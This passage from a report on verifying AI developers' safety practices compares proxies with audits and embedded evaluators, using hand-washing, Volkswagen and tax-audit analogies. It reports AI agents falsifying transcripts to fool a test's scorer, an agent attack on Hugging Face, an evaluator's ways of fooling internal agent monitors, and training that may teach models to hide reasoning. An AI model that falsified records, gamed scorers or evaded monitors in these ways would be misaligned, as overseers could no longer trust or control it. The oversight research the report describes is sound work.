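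*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect at a hospital in Taiwan. Thirty-eight observers, mostly nurses, worked openly, while another 93, mostly medical students, watched covertly during their normal duties and memorized a short code for each result. The researchers matched 3,047 open observations with covert ones from the same department, occupation, type of location and time of day.

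For *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (2022), Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues equipped two intensive-care rooms in São Paulo with dispenser counters and an infrared camera, which kept recording after the human observer left. The table shows how often workers cleaned their hands when they should have.

| Group | Visible observer | No visible observer | Difference (points) |
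|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, all staff | 78.2% | 54.6% | 23.6 |
| Taiwan, nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Taiwan, physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Taiwan, outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| Taiwan, intensive care | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| São Paulo, intensive care (sensors) | 70.6% | 40.3% | 30.3 |

At the hospital in Taiwan, visible observation raised compliance nearly three times as much for nurses as for physicians, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every group's score would not correct for it. Nurses were 16 points ahead of physicians when the observer was visible and 3 points behind when the observer was hidden, and the 3-point gap was small enough to be chance. The hospital had started a campaign for medical students because it had found that doctors had the lowest compliance of all its staff.

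Part of the difference may come from the observers. Nurses may have judged their own colleagues more generously than students did, although both groups took nearly the same course and had to pass the same test.

The São Paulo study avoids that problem because the same sensors produced both figures. The sensors also agreed fairly well with the human observers when both were recording. The observers measured compliance at 56.3% in one phase and 64.7% in the next, while the sensors measured 51.0% and 70.6%, so neither method consistently gave higher figures.

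It is less clear that people washed their hands more because they knew somebody was checking. The observers were off-duty physicians in uniform who, if asked, said they were looking for problems to correct in the unit. As far as the observers knew, the staff never found out what they were recording. A physician's presence alone may have raised compliance, or the observers' short visits may have fallen at times when compliance was higher anyway.

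Staff often recognize an auditor. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control specialist described a nurse who went to warn her colleagues: "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands."

Gel consumption covers every hour of the day and doesn't require an observer, but it is a crude measure. *Ten years of hand hygiene excellence* compared it with observed compliance at award-winning hospitals and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.193. Ignoring ties, this means that in any pair of hospital reports, the one with higher compliance also showed higher consumption about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Observed compliance is inflated, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Increase in consumption of alcohol-based hand rub in German acute care hospitals* notes that some studies find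 a correlation between the two measures and others find none.

Part of the problem is that consumption is measured per patient per day, not per cleaning needed. Suppose staff use 1.5 millilitres of gel each time they clean their hands. On a ward that uses 60 millilitres per patient per day, they clean their hands 40 times, and if 80 cleanings were needed, compliance is 50%. On a quieter ward that uses 30 millilitres, they clean their hands 20 times, and if 25 cleanings were needed, compliance is 80%. Ranking the wards by consumption puts them in the wrong order. Yet consumption has been a mandatory indicator in French hospitals' annual public reports since 2006, according to *Correlation analysis between hand hygiene product consumption trends and healthcare-associated infections*.

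### Cars that passed the laboratory test

In the United States, carmakers must show that a new model meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In the standard laboratory test, the car follows a fixed driving cycle on rollers.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, commissioned West Virginia University to measure car emissions on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for three diesel cars driven around California with portable instruments on board. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on hilly rural roads.

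The two worst cars both met the limit in the California air regulator's laboratory. One emitted 0.016 grams per kilometre there but averaged 0.26 grams, 16 times as much, on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). The EPA did check cars after they had gone on sale, but neither its own tests, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, nor those it required from manufacturers had indicated a problem (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Running the same test on more cars wouldn't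 have helped, because the software would have recognized it every time.

The university's contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). These inexpensive outside measurements revealed what the official programme had missed, mainly because the cars weren't programmed to respond to them.

The road measurements couldn't show why emissions were high. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem that a recall would fix, and the EPA had to investigate further to establish that the software detected when a car was being tested. Three cars were also far too few to estimate how common the problem was.

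Later data from Europe cover many more vehicles. The ICCT examined 1,400 government tests under controlled conditions and found suspiciously high emissions in 85% of those on cars built to the Euro 5 standard and 77% of those on early Euro 6 cars. About 42% of all the tests showed "extreme" emissions, which the ICCT considers an almost certain sign of a prohibited device for weakening emissions controls. Roadside sensors, which measure exhaust as cars drive past, detected extreme emissions in about 75% of engine families. This figure isn't directly comparable with the share of tests, but a higher roadside figure would be expected if some cars emit less in controlled tests. The ICCT set both the suspicious and extreme thresholds itself, and exceeding them doesn't prove that a particular car contains illegal software.

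### Tax audits and food bills

Tax authorities usually audit people they suspect, so the evasion they find isn't typical. For the same reason, AI companies' threat reports don't describe typical misuse. Auditing people at random solves this problem. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, selected a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and didn't audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

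The auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters raised self-reported income but did not affect income that third parties reported.

Audits change what people do afterwards, so an audited group stops being representative. The Danish design could measure this change because it left half of the sample unaudited. The results also suggest that a claim is more trustworthy when an independent source reports the same fact. A cloud company's records would provide such a check on how many chips an AI developer used, but a developer's statement that it tested a model internally usually has no independent report to support it.

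Choosing taxpayers at random doesn't help auditors find income that left no record. If a plumber takes cash and writes nothing down, the audit may find nothing wrong. An employer and employee can also agree to report a low wage and pay the rest in cash, which makes the third-party report wrong too. If auditors find evasion worth 6% of income but detect only 60% of what people hide, actual evasion is 10% of income.

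Economists can look for the missing income in household spending. Suppose employees spend 15% of their income on food, and a self-employed household that reports €30,000 spends €6,000. At the employees' rate, €6,000 of food implies an income of €40,000, so the household has hidden a quarter of its income. The estimate assumes that employees report truthfully, and the Danish audits support this because third parties report most employees' wages.

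But the audits can't confirm that both groups spend the same share of their income on food. If the self-employed spend 18%, perhaps because they entertain clients at home, the true income is about €33,300 and the hidden share is only 10%. The method also misses hidden income that people save, because it doesn't add to their food spending.

If audits of a group find that 15% of income is hidden and food spending suggests 25%, the auditors may have missed some hidden income, or the group may spend more on food than other people with the same income. Neither estimate is certain enough to correct the other, but the difference between them shows roughly how uncertain the answer is.

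### How people respond to measurement

These cases point to three ways in which a measure can fail because of how people respond to it.

People may improve the measured quantity instead of the practice. Plug-in hybrids show that official and actual emissions can differ widely even without illegal software. For cars registered in the EU in 2023, official tests gave average carbon dioxide emissions of 28 grams per kilometre, but the cars' own monitors recorded 138. For 2024, the official figure fell to 24 while the recorded one rose to 145, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, based on an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

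Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, is a well-documented case in AI. Developers could test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is within the margin of error, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from that error. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of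 20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena puts the actual bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. It also says that any developer may test variants and that helping developers find their best model is useful. Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The size of the advantage is therefore disputed, but both sides agree that private testing took place. The leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe the model is, but a developer could run a safety test several times and select among the results in the same way.

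People may also move the behaviour to where nobody measures it, as when employers pay part of a wage in cash. This is hard to document because the data don't capture it. In the closest documented case in AI, Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots got pages through bots posing as ordinary browsers, whose visits don't count against a developer's named crawler. Their experiment doesn't establish that developers chose to use these bots to get around the rules, and some of the bots may have belonged to other companies.

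Finally, people may behave differently when watched, as the nurses in Taiwan did. Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently when tested. In a related case, OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of some transcripts, by their own account to fool the test's automatic scorer. To measure an observer effect properly, researchers would have to compare the same agents on the same tasks with and without signs of a scorer, much as the Taiwanese hospital compared open and covert observers.

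### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Other fields could validate their measures slowly because the practices they measured stayed the same. The São Paulo project took four years, including the time to develop and calibrate its sensors, and hand washing didn't change during that time. A four-year validation of approval clicks in a coding agent would be obsolete before it finished, since changing one default setting in August 2026 altered what the clicks mean. The leaderboard study covered 243 models over just 16 months. Developers also rewrite their safety frameworks, sometimes without announcing what they weakened, whereas Volkswagen couldn't change the emissions limit it had to meet.

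AI safety also offers far fewer cases to compare. Kleven and colleagues could leave half of their sample unaudited and still have about 20,000 people in each group. The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI developers. If someone inspected all nine and compared the results with a proxy, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A moderately good proxy could easily miss that threshold, and one developer that had learned to game the proxy could determine the result.

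There are so few AI developers, however, that a regulator could inspect them all instead of estimating an average from a sample. The statistical methods from taxation and medicine are better suited to AI users, who number in the millions. A provider could randomly assign some users to a visible check and others to a covert one, if the law and the provider's privacy promises allow it.

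## How proxies compare with audits and embedded evaluators

What outsiders can learn from inspecting an AI developer depends on how they inspect it. One inspector may read the developer's documents for a week, while another works in its offices for a year.

### Forms of direct inspection

The lightest form of audit is document review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes "holistic reviews", in which outsiders follow a developer's reasoning from its test results to its conclusion that a model is safe. Reviewers can find logical errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But documents show how the developer meant a safeguard to work, which may differ from how it works in operation. Outsiders can also rerun some of the developer's tests, which may reveal mistakes they would miss by only reading the documents.

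Compliance reviews measure adherence more directly than other types of audit. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes them as independent assessments of whether a developer is following its own safety framework. These reviews may increase compliance as well as measure it, although they cost money and can expose secrets or damage a company's reputation. The result depends on how much the framework requires, since a developer that promises little can comply easily.

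An audit with internal access can go beyond the framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

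| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
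| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

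Embedded evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Charnock and colleagues argue that this access lets evaluators test live systems instead of copies, which quickly become outdated as developers change the originals. Evaluators can also compare the company's documents with how the system behaves and what the staff who run it say, and they can ask about any discrepancy the same day.

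### What completed reviews found

The best-documented reviews so far have been narrow. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

In METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one evaluator attacked part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The evaluator found ways to fool the monitors, as well as agent activity that the system didn't monitor. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside test would probably have missed it. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

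METR's public account doesn't mention any test of whether staff reviewed the monitors' alerts in time, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff received a security alert that agents were misusing an internal server but let the test continue. A review limited to the monitors could have missed that mistake.

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site investigating that attack, but spent six after raising questions about the data. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. The analysis cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation.

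OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap that its reported figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored traffic didn't show. The monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack, so they could not detect it.

METR has also collected internal information without working on site. For its Frontier Risk Report, it sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it didn't need their approval to publish the results. In June 2026, however, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of the evaluation.

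### Proxies and inspections side by side

The table compares the two approaches using documented cases. The cases involve different practices, so they illustrate typical strengths and weaknesses but don't measure the same thing.

| | Proxies | Direct inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anthropic's telemetry study sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers | METR's pilot covered part of one monitoring system at one developer |
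| Depth | Hugging Face's logs recorded what the attacking agents did | Transcripts at OpenAI included the agents' reasoning about why they did it |
| Cost | Hourly checks for changes to a model can cost $2.20 a year | Brundage and colleagues estimate at least $300,000 for the lowest level of audit |
| Timeliness | Endpoint checks can reveal a change within days, but OpenAI published its first misalignment reports 38 to 114 days after discovering incidents | METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, and findings can become outdated within days or weeks |
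| Independence | Website operators can count crawler visits without permission, but providers control telemetry | The developer usually agrees to the scope and may have to approve the report |
| Privacy | Outside researchers saw only aggregate results about Claude conversations | Investigators read unredacted transcripts of OpenAI's agents |
| Resistance to manipulation | A crawler can pose as an ordinary browser | Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated at OpenAI |

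Inspection can be quick, as the six days at OpenAI show, but nobody could afford to inspect thousands of businesses this way. A proxy that costs a few dollars can cover them all.

The privacy comparison also depends on whose records the inspector reads. Transcripts of agents taking a test are much less sensitive than users' conversations with a chatbot. Staff messages fall in between, because a channel about safety may also contain personal information and unrelated business plans. Developers can reduce the risk by having evaluators use company laptops and restricting what they take away.

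### Practices that leave no outside trace

Suppose a developer's framework requires 1,000 attempts to make a model help with a cyberattack, and the developer stops after 200 because none has worked. It can truthfully announce that no attempt succeeded. But by the same rule as for tests of public products, 200 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5%, while 1,000 failures would have lowered that limit to 0.3%. Outsiders can't tell which limit applies unless the developer publishes the number of attempts, but an inspector could compare the test plan with the logs.

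An overruled safety decision can be equally invisible. If a safety team recommends delaying a release and an executive refuses, customers receive the same model they would have received if everyone had agreed to release it. AAL-2 audits include decision records, escalation logs and staff interviews, any of which could reveal the disagreement. If nobody recorded the refusal, the inspector would have to hear about it from someone who was there.

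Outsiders also can't observe training. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to hide what it is doing, which would make monitoring less reliable. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that signs of covert misbehaviour can appear during training and then disappear from view. Tests of the released model may miss these signs, but an evaluator with access to intermediate versions could still find them.

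A leak or an incident may expose any of these practices after the fact. None of the proxies can show how common the practices are, because the exposed cases are unlikely to be typical.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access like an employee's, but they have carried out the promise quite differently.

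Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It can't block METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosafety organization that conducts narrow reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

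OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their safeguards and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second study, of the company's monitors, still depends on agreement about its scope.
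- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The four projects address useful questions, but thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the biggest gap for measuring adherence. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer because it covers how test results affect model release decisions.

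The assessors also have limited access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

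Formal permission also does little good if employees are afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the remaining staff may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

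### How an inspection can mislead

Financial auditing shows why it matters who pays the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

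This gives readers a reason to discount a favourable report from Accenture, though it isn't evidence that Accenture will be lenient. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to return unless a contract or law guarantees access.

An audit can also be correct but misleading, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, auditors might correctly find that a company's main chatbot has good safeguards, but that finding is weak evidence about the company as a whole if an internal model with broader permissions has poor ones. Readers may also assume that any audit rules out fraud, which the two lower assurance levels were never meant to do.

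Advance notice gives a developer time to select documents and prepare staff, and people may behave differently under observation, as health workers did in the hand-washing studies. Unannounced visits are standard in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene, but they are harder to arrange at an AI developer, which may need to vet the visitors and set up secure devices. A permanent team avoids some of these problems, because a company can't stage its behaviour every day for a year. But the team may grow too friendly with its hosts, so Charnock and colleagues suggest having the team's off-site colleagues periodically review its findings.

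Restrictions on publication distort the overall picture as well as individual reports. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews and four find serious failures. If the developers block three of those four, the public sees serious failures in one of seven reviews (14%) instead of four of ten (40%). Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses that are meant to make developers more willing to take part but would allow such blocking. They recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers be able to remove only narrowly defined information.

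Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can withhold some of the evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that this could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so that readers at least know something is missing.

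### Calibrating a proxy with audits

Proxies cover many organizations shallowly, and audits cover a few in depth. Combining them can give a better estimate than either alone.

Suppose 1,000 businesses deploy AI agents under a rule that requires human oversight, and a proxy flags 100 of the businesses as likely violators. Auditors then inspect a random sample of the flagged businesses and a random sample of the rest.

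| Group | Businesses | Audited | Violations found | Violation rate | Estimated violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 39 | | 150 |

The estimated violation rate is 150 / 1,000, or 15%. The share of businesses flagged, 10%, is too low because the violators the proxy misses outnumber the compliant businesses it flags. Dividing the violations found by the number of audits gives 39 / 140, or 28%, which is too high because auditors visited half of the flagged businesses but only a tenth of the others.

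The audits also measure the proxy's accuracy. It flagged about 60 of the estimated 150 violators, a sensitivity of 40%. It wrongly flagged about 40 of the 850 businesses that complied, so its specificity is about 95%.

These estimates depend on choosing the unflagged businesses at random. If auditors instead visited businesses that had drawn complaints, they might find violations in 27 of 90. Applying that 30% to all 900 would raise the estimated total to 330 violators and lower the proxy's apparent sensitivity to 18%. If the auditors relied on volunteers, they might find only 2 violations in 90. The estimate would then fall to 80 violators, and the proxy would seem to catch 75% of them. If the auditors skipped the unflagged group, they couldn't tell how many violators the proxy missed.

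Chance also makes the estimated total uncertain. With these samples, its 95% range is roughly 96 to 204 violators, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Auditing the other 50 flagged businesses would barely narrow the range, but auditing 50 more unflagged businesses instead would narrow it to about 108 to 192, if the violation rates stayed the same. A regulator should therefore audit flagged businesses to catch violators, but use most of its audits on unflagged businesses if it wants to estimate how common violations are.

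The calculation also assumes that audits find every violation. If audits find only three-quarters of the violations in each group, the true rate is 20%, though the proxy's sensitivity is still 40%.

There are too few frontier developers to sample in this way, but an embedded evaluator could use the same method on activity within one company. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million agent runs. The evaluator could read a random selection of both flagged and unflagged runs to learn what the monitor misses. Finding rare problems would require a large sample. Charnock and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which models grade many transcripts and people check a smaller sample.

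Proxies can also show when an audit has expired. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor approved one version of a model, a cheap daily test of the public service could reveal that the developer had changed the model. The test couldn't show whether the new version was less safe, but it would give the auditor a reason to check again.

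### Who can compel an inspection

Random audits require the power to inspect organizations that don't want to take part. The European Union has the broadest such powers over AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

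The Commission's AI Office used its investigative powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In another, the office asked developers about security, external evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market.

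In October, the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* reports that the Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient. As of October 15, the Office had announced no violation or penalty.

These requests amount to a compulsory document review, backed by fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. An evaluation could reveal a dangerous capability but probably not whether an executive had overruled the safety team, so the Office would still need documents to find that out.

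The Office's power over internal testing is disputed. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the rules don't apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. On that reading, the Office could investigate a failed test environment only after the failure had affected someone outside the company.

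Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028. They will cover compliance with the section of the law that requires developers to publish a safety framework. The developer hires the auditor, so the law does not remove the conflict of interest over payment.

Elsewhere in the United States, developers' promises remain voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who work without uniform rules and have little bargaining power.

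Lawsuits may also give outsiders access to a company's internal records. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case proceeds, the state can use legal discovery to demand internal records, including ones that OpenAI's chosen assessors may never see. The public might not see them either, because courts can seal commercially sensitive evidence.
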